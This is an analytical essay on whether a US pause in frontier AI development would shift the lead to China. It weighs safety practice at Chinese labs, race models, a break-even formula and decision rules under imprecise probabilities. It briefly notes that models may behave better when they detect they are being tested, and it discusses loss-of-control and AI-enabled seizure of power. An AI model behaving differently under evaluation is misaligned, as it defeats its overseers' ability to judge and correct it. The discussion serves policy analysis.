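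It is less clear how high a priority this is. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for roughly two weeks over cybersecurity risk, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, and then released a model whose safeguards Anthropic's researchers could easily defeat. The Future of Life Institute calls the Chinese companies' habit of leaving such matters to the government "complete passivity". If that is right, AI safety in China depends heavily on the government's judgement. Beijing could tighten practice at every laboratory at once if it became alarmed, but until then few are likely to do more than it asks.

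Chinese developers would probably be somewhat more likely to lose control of their models, because fewer of them are used to testing for that risk. The evidence doesn't support a large difference, though. Outside evaluators could gather better evidence by running the same loss-of-control tests on unreleased models in both countries and checking whether laboratories delay models that fail. Such tests would be hard to arrange, and models may behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

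### Whether a lead would last

A developer with a careless safety record could do its damage within a week. An authoritarian state would need longer to dominate other countries, so it could impose its own order only if its lead lasted or if it did something irreversible before the lead ended.

The usual reason to expect a lasting lead is runaway growth. Suppose China is nine months ahead and its best AI is now twice as capable as America's, on some scale where such a comparison makes sense. The table shows what that ratio would be later if both countries followed the same path nine months apart.

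| How ability grows | Now | After 6 months | After 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the same amount every month | 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| By the same percentage every month | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| By a percentage that rises in step with ability | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The bottom row shows an intelligence explosion, and why people who expect one treat a few months as decisive. This growth can't continue for long, because on these numbers ability would become infinite in the ninth month. A shortage of chips, electricity or something else would slow it first, and the follower could then reach the same level nine months later. So even runaway growth may give the leader a huge but only temporary advantage.

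Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a country could win an AI race for good only by permanently disabling its competitor, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Another government with a similar opportunity might decide differently, so the leading country's intentions matter as well as its technology.

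Anthropic thinks a government that gained a new AI capability, such as finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, could put it to military use within weeks. It points out that if a Chinese laboratory had built something like Claude Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. CNAS (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers whose systems pose serious security challenges for the United States, and says the Communist Party treats advanced AI as essential to modernising its military.

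Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, since many American, Russian and Chinese nuclear systems aren't on networks that an attacker could reach. This is a good argument against the threat of hacking, but it doesn't apply to the submarine-detecting sensors and swarms of interceptors that Aschenbrenner describes. The leading country would have to manufacture and deploy those, however, which might take longer than its lead lasted.

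Military power depends on manufacturing and logistics as well as AI, which is part of why Bauschard questions the fear of a Chinese lead. But China is the world's largest manufacturer, so it may be better placed than the United States to turn a lead in AI models into weapons.

### Leaky knowledge and changing leaders

Arbel and Tokson also argue that moving first brings few lasting advantages in AI, because knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but the release showed that training a model to reason at length worked. DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on skills that engineers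 can learn only by practice.

The commercial advantage of being first looks weak as well. Customers can switch when a cheaper or better AI model appears, and they have less reason to stay than users of a social network, who would lose touch with their friends by leaving. The leading AI companies also change places often. China could still make money from a lead, but it would have to keep offering better or cheaper models to hold on to its customers.

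If knowledge leaks this easily, the United States could also recover from a pause. Its developers would resume with far more chips than their Chinese competitors and could learn from Chinese results. If Anthropic is right that a durable lead comes from compute, a Chinese lead gained during the pause would be fragile, because it would come from extra time rather than more chips. The lead would be much more durable if runaway growth began during the pause, or if China used its lead to obtain the chips it lacked.

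Arbel and Tokson's case is weak on superintelligence. They grant that its strategic advantages could be enormous, but reply that building it before anyone can control it would be reckless. That is a reason not to race, but it doesn't show that a country that did control superintelligence would lose its lead. They also doubt that having AI do AI research will bring runaway growth, because technologies usually run into diminishing returns. This is plausible, though the acceleration at Anthropic means that diminishing returns had not set in by the autumn of 2026.

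Bauschard asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. People on either side can test their predictions only if they answer these questions. He would also want to know whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, can defeat the other side's countermeasures and will last beyond the next release. Even for one model, the size of the gap can depend on the skill being measured. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, to be about level overall with an American model from the previous December, but in hacking with one from February. By that measure, it was six months behind in general ability and four months behind in a skill with direct military use.

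Nobody can yet say whether a lead in AI would last, but researchers can gather evidence by tracking how long the second developer takes to match each breakthrough, whether AI keeps speeding up research when chips are scarce, and whether defenders fix software faster than attackers find new flaws. If followers keep catching up sooner even as research accelerates, there is less reason to fear permanent dominance.

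### Repression without enforcers

If a Chinese lead lasted, it could lock in authoritarian rule. The argument, which Anthropic shares with Aschenbrenner, is that AI would free dictators from needing human enforcers, who sometimes refuse orders. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government replaced him and the army went in. That October the security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Refusal protects people only when enough enforcers refuse at once. Obedient machines would never refuse, and AI clerks would not leak documents, stall or warn a neighbour.

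AI could also weaken a slower restraint on rulers, their need for subjects who work and pay taxes. That need gives rulers an interest in keeping people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If machines did most of the work, a government could more safely ignore people who were unhappy with it.

Rulers would still die, and the people around them would still quarrel over who comes next. Central control of the machines might even make coups easier, because whoever seized the command system would get the whole army at once. The argument is therefore stronger for the survival of a system of rule than for that of any particular ruler.

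There is good evidence that the Chinese government would use AI for political control. Anthropic describes the facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications that security agencies use in Xinjiang. According to the rights group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026), the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group found in July that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, which suggests that the censors were mostly concerned with readers in China. None of this shows that AI could make the Communist Party's rule permanent, since no government has yet replaced its police and soldiers with machines.

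The lead may also matter little to repression inside China. A government doesn't need the best AI in the world to watch its own citizens, and Beijing could probably have good enough systems while remaining nine months behind. If so, an American pause would add little to the danger Chinese citizens already face. It would add more to the danger for everyone else, through conquest, pressure on weaker countries or the sale of repressive technology to other dictators. Most of the extra harm from losing the lead therefore depends on how far Chinese power would reach beyond China, and for how long.

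### Concentrated power in a democracy

Soldiers and officials protect democracies in the same way. An elected leader who wanted to ignore the courts or cancel an election would need police, soldiers and civil servants to cooperate. AI that obeyed a single chain of command would remove that protection in Washington as well as in Beijing. The head of an AI company could also become a threat if the company's systems did much of the government's work or the company kept its most powerful models for itself. Bauschard asks why anybody assumes that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Even if it did, a handful of people might hold that control.

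In an early example from 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and the company gave up the contract because it was worried about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, according to the Future of Life Institute. The company refused much as an officer might, but such a refusal is a weak safeguard because a government can turn to a competitor. Anthropic also had limited knowledge of how the military used its model. When its CEO, Dario Amodei, was asked about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how it had been used, and maintained that a human had kept the final decision.

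Checks inside the companies are not much stronger. The same index recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. A few people may therefore end up in charge of decisive systems, whichever country builds them first.

This reply reduces the difference between a democratic and an authoritarian lead but doesn't eliminate it. Power in China is already concentrated, so its rulers would only need AI to help them keep it. In a democracy, someone would first have to take power from voters, courts, legislatures and rival companies, any of which could stop the attempt. A democratic lead is safer to the extent that these checks still work when decisive AI systems arrive.

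A pause could make it either harder or easier for a democracy's own leaders to abuse AI. It would give legislators time to require, for instance, that military AI refuse unlawful orders and that no single official can secretly change its instructions. A close race would give them less time and would make secrecy and emergency powers easier to justify. But enforcing a pause requires a government agency with great authority over the country's most powerful technology, and a leader who wanted to abuse AI could use that authority. Relevant evidence includes whether legislatures pass such limits, whether independent testers can confirm that government systems obey them, and how governments have used their existing surveillance powers.

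The likelihood of permanent repression in either country is a factual question, but how bad it would be is mainly a value judgement. Someone who cares most about human survival may think permanent dictatorship much less bad than extinction, because billions of people would go on living, many of them comfortably. But someone who thinks freedom is most of what makes a life or a civilisation worth having may think it nearly as bad. Studies of life under existing dictatorships can inform that judgement, but two people could accept every finding and still disagree.

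## When the shift in the lead makes a pause harmful

A pause can cause some displacement and still do more good than harm. A little algebra shows how much displacement is too much.

### The break-even point

Let p be the chance that democracies hold the lead if there is no pause, and d the displacement. V_D and V_A are the expected values of a democratic and an authoritarian lead, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe under each. The pause changes the value of a democratic lead by s, the safety gain, and the value of an authoritarian lead by g. The change g would be positive if Chinese developers used safety research that Americans had done during the pause, and negative if the pause made somebody more reckless.

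Without a pause, the expected value is pV_D + (1 − p)V_A. With one, it is (p − d)(V_D + s) + (1 − p + d)(V_A + g). Subtracting the one from the other gives:

**change in value = (p − d)s + (1 − p + d)g − d(V_D − V_A)**

Setting this to zero and solving for d gives the point beyond which the pause does harm:

**break-even d = [ps + (1 − p)g] ÷ [(V_D − V_A) + s − g]**

The numerator is what the pause would gain if it never changed who led, and the denominator is the loss each time it does. The formula works only if the denominator is positive, meaning that a democratic lead after the pause is better than an authoritarian one. Since d can't exceed p, a break-even point above p means that no amount of displacement could make the pause harmful.

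In this example, which uses invented numbers, catastrophe is worth 0 and a surviving democratic future is worth 1. Without a pause, democracies have a 90 percent chance of leading. The pause cuts the risk of catastrophe under their lead from 20 percent to 15. Under an authoritarian lead, the risk is 25 percent with or without the pause. So p is 0.9, V_D is 0.80, s is 0.05 and g is 0. If a surviving authoritarian future is worth 0.6, V_A is 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.45. The break-even displacement is then 0.045 ÷ 0.40, or about 11 percentage points. A pause that lowered the democracies' chance of leading from 90 to 80 percent would do slightly more good than harm, and one that lowered it to 75 percent would do more harm than good.

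| Worth of a surviving authoritarian future | V_A | Break-even displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 of a democratic one | 0.675 | 26 points |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 11 points |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 6 points |

Two people who both think authoritarian rule would be terrible can disagree about how terrible and still largely agree about the pause. Lowering the value assigned to an authoritarian future from 0.6 to 0.1 takes only 5 points off the break-even displacement, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 takes off 15. The size of the safety gain matters at least as much. With the authoritarian future valued at 0.6, a pause that cut the risk only to 18 percent would break even at 5 points of displacement, and one that cut it to 10 percent would break even at 20. So Patel's question about what the pause is for affects the answer as much as most questions about China do.

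*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* challenges supporters of a race to explain what good it does to reach AGI a year or two before China and then stand by while China catches up. If a democratic leader wouldn't use its lead for anything, the two kinds of lead would end in much the same world, and V_D and V_A would be close together. That would make the fraction's denominator small and the break-even displacement large.

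### From months of lead to displacement

Earlier estimates suggest that a six-month American stop would shrink a nine-month lead by 4.5 to 6 months. That loss can't go straight into the formula because it is measured in months, while displacement is a change in probability. The effect of each lost month on that probability depends on how likely the race is to be close when someone builds decisive systems.

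Suppose the best guess is that the United States will be nine months ahead at that moment, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is seven months, the true lead falls within seven months of the guess about two thirds of the time, and the chance that the United States is ahead is 90 percent, as in the example. If the standard deviation is 3.5 months, the chance that it is ahead is over 99 percent.

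| Months of lead lost | Displacement if the standard deviation is 7 months | Displacement if it is 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 points | 1 point |
| 3 | 10 points | 4 points |
| 6 | 23 points | 19 points |
| 9 | 40 points | 49 points |

With the wider spread, a loss of 4.5 to 6 months means a displacement of 16 to 23 points. In the example, someone who values the authoritarian future at 0.9 could accept that loss, but someone who values it at 0.6 could accept losing only about 3.4 months, and someone who values it at 0.1 only about two.

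A pause changes who leads mostly in close races, where a democratic leader would have been in a hurry anyway. If the risk of catastrophe under a democratic lead is 30 percent in those cases instead of 20, losing the lead does less harm than the formula assumes, and the break-even displacement rises from 11 points to 15.

A country can also lose the lead and regain it before it matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader with a six-month lead and a follower that gets 81 percent of its initial progress by copying. Because copying gets harder as the gap closes, the leader can halt for 12 months before the follower catches up. That matches the earlier calculation for Chinese developers who could make only a fifth of their normal progress alone. If the leader halts for 36 months, the follower overtakes it, but the original leader still finishes first, in month 39.6. This is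 because the follower has nothing left to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date.

The result depends on the follower being weak. When Gan assumes the follower has as much compute as the leader and does not need to copy, the same six-month lead disappears in 4.4 months. A six-month halt would then lose the lead, though it would be fairly safe against the weaker follower.

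Some rules cause no displacement. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* points out that the United States can make it easier to report incidents or clarify who is liable for harm without slowing its developers. If d is zero and g is not negative, any safety gain justifies the rule.

### A narrower lead can make the leader less careful

So far we have treated s, the safety that the pause adds, as a fixed number. But developers may take fewer precautions when their lead narrows, which could make s negative. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Shulman later made the slack argument against early pauses.

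In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it succeeds rather than causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at an enmity of 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

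Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times e. The cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The expected gain equals the added risk when the safety level is μ/(en), so this is the equilibrium level, capped at 1.

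If all capabilities are public, the size of the lead determines how safe the leader can be at a given level of enmity. To overtake a leader with safety level S and a lead of Δ, the second team must cut its own safety to S − Δ, which gives it an S − Δ chance of a good outcome. Staying behind is worth S(1 − e), where e is enmity. The two are equal when S = Δ/e, so the leader can set its safety level as high as its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, before the second team gains by overtaking.

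This makes it easy to see how a pause could backfire. At an enmity of 1, a leader whose lead is 0.5 has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. If a pause cuts the lead to 0.3, the chance rises to 70 percent. Research done during the pause would have to reduce the risk by 20 points just to bring s back to zero. At an enmity of 0.25, the same pause would do no damage, because either lead is large enough for complete safety. (These leads are in the model's units of capability and don't convert into months.)

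More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, more information usually does too. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that knows nothing about any team's capability has to choose a middling level of safety, while one that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut safety further. When enmity is low, though, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. And when teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters enough.

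A national pause could affect both of these factors. If an American law made rival companies act as one, there would be fewer teams, which would generally be safer. But if developers moved abroad to escape the law, there might be more teams. If the pause included public reporting, everyone would also learn how close the race was. By the model's logic, that is reassuring when the lead is wide, but dangerous when it is narrow and enmity is high.

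In the model, teams choose their safety level once, with no time to learn and no government to set a minimum. A legal pause would provide both the time and the minimum. The negative s is therefore most relevant after a pause ends, when American developers can race again with a smaller lead. If the law also required precautions after the restart, developers couldn't drop those precautions in response to the smaller lead.

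### Frustrated followers

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which a follower can gamble on winning, whereas in Armstrong and his co-authors' model the leader always wins if capabilities are public. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and in each period they can wait or deploy it. Deploying a more capable version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster for both states. Waiting lets a state learn to use the technology more safely, but the other state may deploy first.

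According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a narrower lead can raise or lower the danger, depending on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the follower is. When rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower doesn't deploy a risky technology until it catches up, so catching up adds to the danger. When the rivals are very hostile and the follower is close behind, the follower cuts corners to have any chance of winning. The shared risk then falls if it draws level, because it can compete without being so reckless.

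The effect of an American pause depends largely on how far behind China is at the start. If China is too far behind to gamble, a pause could bring it close enough to do so, which would make s negative. If China is already close and desperate, a pause that let it catch up might make it less desperate, which would make s larger.

The roles could also reverse if China took the lead during a long pause. American developers would restart from behind with far more chips and a strong fear of losing, so they would closely fit the description of a capable and frustrated follower. They might then take risks they would never have taken while ahead, making an authoritarian lead more dangerous than it would have been without the pause. That would make g negative. If the pause raised the risk of catastrophe under an authoritarian lead from 25 to 30 percent, the break-even displacement in the example with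 the authoritarian future at 0.6 would fall only from 11 points to 10, because democracies were very likely to lead in that example. If their chance of leading without a pause were 50 percent, the break-even displacement would fall from 6 points to 2.

Safety research can backfire too, because actors take more risks once a technology seems safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research during a pause cuts the chance that each use of a system causes a disaster from 20 percent to 10. If governments respond by using such systems three times instead of once, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 27 percent. This effect is strongest where governments had been holding back out of fear. When they are already using their most dangerous systems, making those systems safer reduces the risk.

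### Slowing down at the wrong time

A pause can also increase the danger without making anyone behave differently. In Gan's model, the dangerous period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and lasts 18 months at full speed. The leader alone would have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in that period. If both countries race, the chance that either causes one is 80 percent. If the leader halts for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety while the follower keeps going, that chance falls to 29 percent.

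Other ways of slowing down make things worse. The table compares the leader's own risk, ignoring the follower, with the risk from both countries.

| Leader's policy | Leader's own risk | Risk from both countries |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 80% |
| A monthly ceiling on risk | 65% | 97% |
| A delay before new models can help with research | 68% | 87% |

Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous. The follower, which learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate, then has time to build equally dangerous systems alongside it. A rule that spread the delay over the whole period did much better. It gave 5 percent of compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety throughout, and the combined risk fell to 41 percent.

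The delay on new models is the same kind of rule as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, so this result is a warning about his plan. Gan starts from a very high risk and chose most of the inputs for illustration, so the result isn't a forecast. The results also assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other's. If each country's systems remained dangerous until that country had finished, even a 24-month pause by both would leave the risk at 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

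In the break-even formula, V_D and s therefore have to include disasters caused by the country in second place. An evaluation that covers only American laboratories could show a safety gain from a pause that makes the world as a whole less safe. The same point is also a reason to stop early, contrary to Shulman's advice to save the lead for the end.

### When a leader should stop although its rival won't

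In some models, a leader can gain by pausing alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race to superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause for maximum safety. The best choice depends on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a loss of control would be.

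In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states pause without an agreement if catastrophe is bad enough. If it is less bad, each may be willing to pause only if the other does, or both may race. In another case, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader is far enough ahead to expect to win anyway, while the follower sees a small chance to overtake and doesn't fear catastrophe enough to give it up. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. The break-even formula also favors pausing from far ahead, because such a pause causes little displacement. But in the model, a pause removes all of the leader's risk, which is far more than anyone expects from a few months' delay.

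*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a rule for when to restart. It models two companies and a safety threshold that rises steadily. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then stops until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower always races. A government that copied this rule would pause for as long as its lead lasted, so the pause could end before or after any date written into a law. But it would need to know how close its rival was, and estimates of the lead can be off by months.

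The leader also can't count on fear to slow the follower. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a disaster that would hit both sides may not deter either from racing. If a country expects to suffer the same catastrophe whether it or its rival builds the system, the catastrophe gives it no reason to hold back, and it still has the advantage of being first to gain. This reasoning fails if a country's own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely, as supporters of a pause believe.

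### Racing compared with giving up

A post on an online forum used a Monte Carlo simulation to compare two American choices, racing China and leaving the race. Such a simulation draws uncertain inputs at random many times and averages the results. The post's author expected racing to come out worse, but it came out better. The table gives the average inputs, with extinction worth 0 and a safe international project worth about 1.

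| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China builds it after the United States gives up | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| An international project builds it | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The expected value was 0.75 for racing and 0.72 for giving up. The post put China about a year behind, but these averages imply that the United States won only 53 percent of the simulated races. The simulation drew the two countries' completion dates separately, so China often finished many years earlier by chance. The author later made the Chinese date depend on the American one and reported almost no change in the results.

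The break-even formula gives a net loss of 0.03, the same as the difference between the simulated averages. If the United States gives up, it never leads, so d equals p, or 0.53, and s drops out. China is no longer in a hurry, which makes g about 0.08. The loss from giving up the lead is 0.53 × 0.215, or about 0.11, and subtracting g leaves 0.03.

Readers objected that few supporters of a pause want the United States to leave the race for good, and that an American slowdown would probably slow China too. In the simulation, China always finishes first once the United States stops racing, so the result is evidence against leaving for good but little evidence about a short pause. If a short pause halved the risk under an American lead to 5 percent and left the risk under a Chinese lead at 20 percent, then with the post's other inputs it would break even at a displacement of about 10 points,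 far below 53.

Another forum user, using a rougher model, concluded the opposite, that racing destroys about half the expected value of the future. The user assumed that racing raises America's chance of winning only from 70 to 75 percent, while cutting the chance of solving alignment from 50 to 25 percent. A critic replied that an indefinite American pause would surely leave the chance of winning below 70 percent. The results differ largely because the policy in the first model gives up all 53 points of America's chance of winning, while the policy in the second gives up five.

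The original post also considered giving up the race to campaign for an international project. Campaigning did worse than racing with a 10 percent chance of success and better with a 20 percent chance. By the post's figures, the break-even point was between 12 and 13 percent. But one advocate of such a project objected that the United States could keep racing until China agreed to join. Negotiating on those terms would not shift the lead to China, so even a small chance of success could make the attempt worthwhile.

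## What to conclude when the probabilities are not precise

The break-even formula needs numbers for displacement, the safety gain and the worth of an authoritarian future, and the evidence for all three is thin. Some philosophers think that people with so little evidence shouldn't force themselves to name a number, even if that leaves them unable to say whether a pause does more good than harm.

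### Why a best guess can seem arbitrary

Every action has effects that nobody can foresee. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that people can ignore most of these effects when making a decision. Helping an old woman across the road might, through a chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century. But not helping her might do the same, and the two possibilities are equally plausible, so they cancel out.

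Greaves describes a harder problem, complex cluelessness, in which there are real reasons to expect better long-run effects from one option, real reasons to expect them from the other, and no clear way to weigh the two. She mostly discusses charity, but she thinks large government decisions, such as whether to go to war, have the same structure. A national pause also has this structure. It gives time to both safety researchers and Chinese developers, but the effects are not symmetric, so we can't assume they cancel out.

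Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) uses pausing AI as his main example in *Should you go with your best guess?* He imagines someone who has thought hard about the time a pause would gain and the ground it would give to reckless developers. This person also worries that a pause might come while models are still too different from the dangerous ones to teach researchers much, or that unused computing power and methods might build up and cause a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards. If forced to answer, they would say that a pause reduces the risk, but this feels so arbitrary that they doubt they should give any answer.

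The value of an authoritarian future is even harder to estimate, because the phrase covers many different worlds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mild regime that loosens over time is worth 0.95 times as much as a democratic future, and a harsh, permanent one 0.05 times as much. Someone who thinks the mild regime is 80 percent likely would value an authoritarian future at 0.77 on average, while someone who thinks it is 20 percent likely would value it at 0.23. It is hard to judge from past dictatorships who is right, because the future regime would have AI that no government has yet had.

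### Sets of probabilities

Philosophers represent this kind of uncertainty with imprecise credences, a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Each assignment reflects a reasonable way of weighing the evidence. A pause is robustly positive if its expected outcome is better than that of no pause on every assignment, and robustly negative if it is worse on every assignment.

Imprecise probabilities differ from an ordinary margin of error. A forecaster who puts displacement at 15 points, give or take 10, can still act on 15 as a best guess. Someone whose credences run from 5 to 25 points has no best guess within that range and may not expect to find one by thinking longer.

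The ends of the range can be arbitrary too, since it is hard to say why it should stop at 25 and not 27. DiGiovanni accepts this, but thinks a range with arbitrary ends is still less falsely precise than a single number.

### The pause example with ranges

In the earlier example, democracies have a 90 percent chance of leading if there is no pause. The risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if they lead and 25 percent if authoritarian rivals do. Now suppose displacement is between 3 and 30 points, the safety gain is between 0.01 and 0.10, and a surviving authoritarian future is worth between 0.1 and 0.9 of a democratic one. With the wider of the two spreads used earlier, that range of displacement means losing between one and about seven months of lead.

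| | Best case for the pause | Worst case for the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 3 points | 30 points |
| Safety gain | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Worth of a surviving authoritarian future | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value added by greater safety | +0.087 | +0.006 |
| Value lost through displacement | −0.004 | −0.218 |
| **Change in value** | **+0.08** | **−0.21** |

The pause is therefore neither robustly positive nor robustly negative, but that doesn't make it equal in value to carrying on. If the two options were exactly equal, any small extra benefit would make the pause better. Here, an extra benefit of 0.01 on every assignment only moves the range to between −0.20 and +0.09, which still includes zero. The benefit would have to exceed 0.21 to make the pause robustly positive.

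DiGiovanni makes the same point about the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, which nearly 34,000 people signed. If the number rose to 40,000, someone who gives weight to the signatories' opinion would have slightly more reason to favour a pause. But someone who had no idea whether a pause was good or bad would still be unable to tell.

Good research on one question may not be enough either. The next table shows the case where one of the three quantities is known exactly and the other two keep their full ranges.

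| What researchers establish | Change in value |
|---|---|
| An authoritarian future is worth 0.6 | −0.10 to +0.08 |
| The safety gain is 0.05 | −0.19 to +0.04 |
| Displacement is 10 points | −0.06 to +0.07 |

The sign could still be positive or negative in every row. Learning the displacement reduces the worst-case loss the most, so displacement is probably the best of the three to study first, though a very high or very low value would be far more useful than a middling one.

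### What the decision rules allow

Choosing the option with the highest expected value requires a single set of probabilities. People with many sets need another rule, and philosophers disagree about which one.

| Rule | When it allows an option | Verdict in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | No single alternative is better on every assignment | Pausing and not pausing are both allowed |
| Liberal rule | The option is best on at least one assignment | Both are allowed |
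| Restrictive rule | No alternative is better on any assignment | Neither is allowed |
| Worst expected value | Its lowest expected value is higher than any alternative's lowest | Do not pause |
| Minimax regret | The most it could lose by comparison with an alternative is smallest | Do not pause |

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that we can't rule out maximality, because it doesn't require a preference that the evidence doesn't support. Its weakness is that it permits so many choices. Mogensen compares a charity that saves a young child's life for about $4,500 by handing out malaria nets with one that spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. The long-run effects of the nets on population, growth and the risk of extinction are so hard to judge that maximality lets a donor who cares only about doing the most good choose the wish. Some philosophers take that as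 proof that something has gone wrong. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual ranking of charities is right, but doesn't know how to defend it without understating the uncertainty.

Maximality can also allow a series of choices that is plainly bad as a whole. Mogensen describes a case from the philosopher Adam Elga in which maximality allows a person to refuse two bets, one after the other, although accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Similarly, a government might start a pause, which maximality allows, and abandon it three months later before the safety work has produced anything, which maximality may also allow. The country would then have lost three months of its lead for nothing, which is worse than never pausing, whichever probability assignment in the example is used. A government that follows maximality should therefore choose a whole plan, including when to stop, rather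 than decide month by month.

The liberal rule agrees with maximality when there are only two options, but with more options it can forbid compromises that maximality allows. Suppose there are two probability assignments. On the first, a full halt gains 8 points, pacing gains 3 and doing nothing gains 0. On the second, the halt loses 21, pacing loses 2 and doing nothing still gains 0. The liberal rule forbids pacing because it is not the best option on either assignment. Maximality allows it because neither alternative beats it on both. This counts against the liberal rule, since a government unsure between two extremes has good reason to consider something in between.

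Greaves doubts that a rule that allows every option, or one that forbids every option, explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. She finds it more promising to say that there is no settled fact about whether an option is allowed. That may describe the discomfort well, but it doesn't help a legislature decide how to vote.

The rule that compares worst expected values favors not pausing. The pause has its lowest expected value when displacement is 30 points, the safety gain is 0.01 and an authoritarian future is worth 0.1. That value is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.075, or 0.516, whereas the lowest without a pause is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.075, or 0.7275. Minimax regret, which DiGiovanni mentions as a possible alternative, also favors not pausing, because a pause could lower expected value by as much as 0.21 but raise it by at most 0.08.

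*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a 2026 essay replying to DiGiovanni, also compares the options by their worst cases, but finds a tie because somebody might build and use a misaligned system with or without a pause. The essay compares the worst possible outcomes regardless of how likely they are. The rule in the table compares averages, so it can distinguish between the two options even when both might end in catastrophe.

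But the verdict against pausing depends on how high the risk of catastrophe might be. Suppose the risk under a democratic lead without a pause could be anywhere from 20 to 70 percent. A pause always removes at least a quarter of that risk, and an authoritarian lead always adds five percentage points to it. At a 70 percent risk, the lowest expected value is 0.295 with a pause and 0.2725 without one, so the rule narrowly favours pausing. If the risk could be at most 60 percent, the rule would still reject the pause, because the lowest expected value would be 0.344 with a pause and 0.364 without one. For someone using this rule, the decision would depend on whether the highest estimate they take seriously is 60 or 70 percent, and the chance that the risk is only 20 percent would get no weight. Mogensen objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

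DiGiovanni suggests that when expected outcomes leave several options open, people can choose among them for other reasons, such as moral rules that don't depend on total consequences. Häggström's principle that anyone on track to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what others do, could settle the choice in favour of a pause, or a government's duty to protect its citizens from foreign domination could settle it against one. People can apply either principle without estimating displacement, but those who disagree about the pause will probably disagree about which principle comes first.

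### Whether to trust the best guess anyway

Many people reject imprecise credences altogether. Greaves calls this the sceptical position and allows that it may be right. On this view, a rational person settles on a probability by whatever means and acts on it, so the special problem disappears. Greaves points out that people choose careers and decide whether to have children with no clear way of weighing the reasons, and most don't find this especially troubling.

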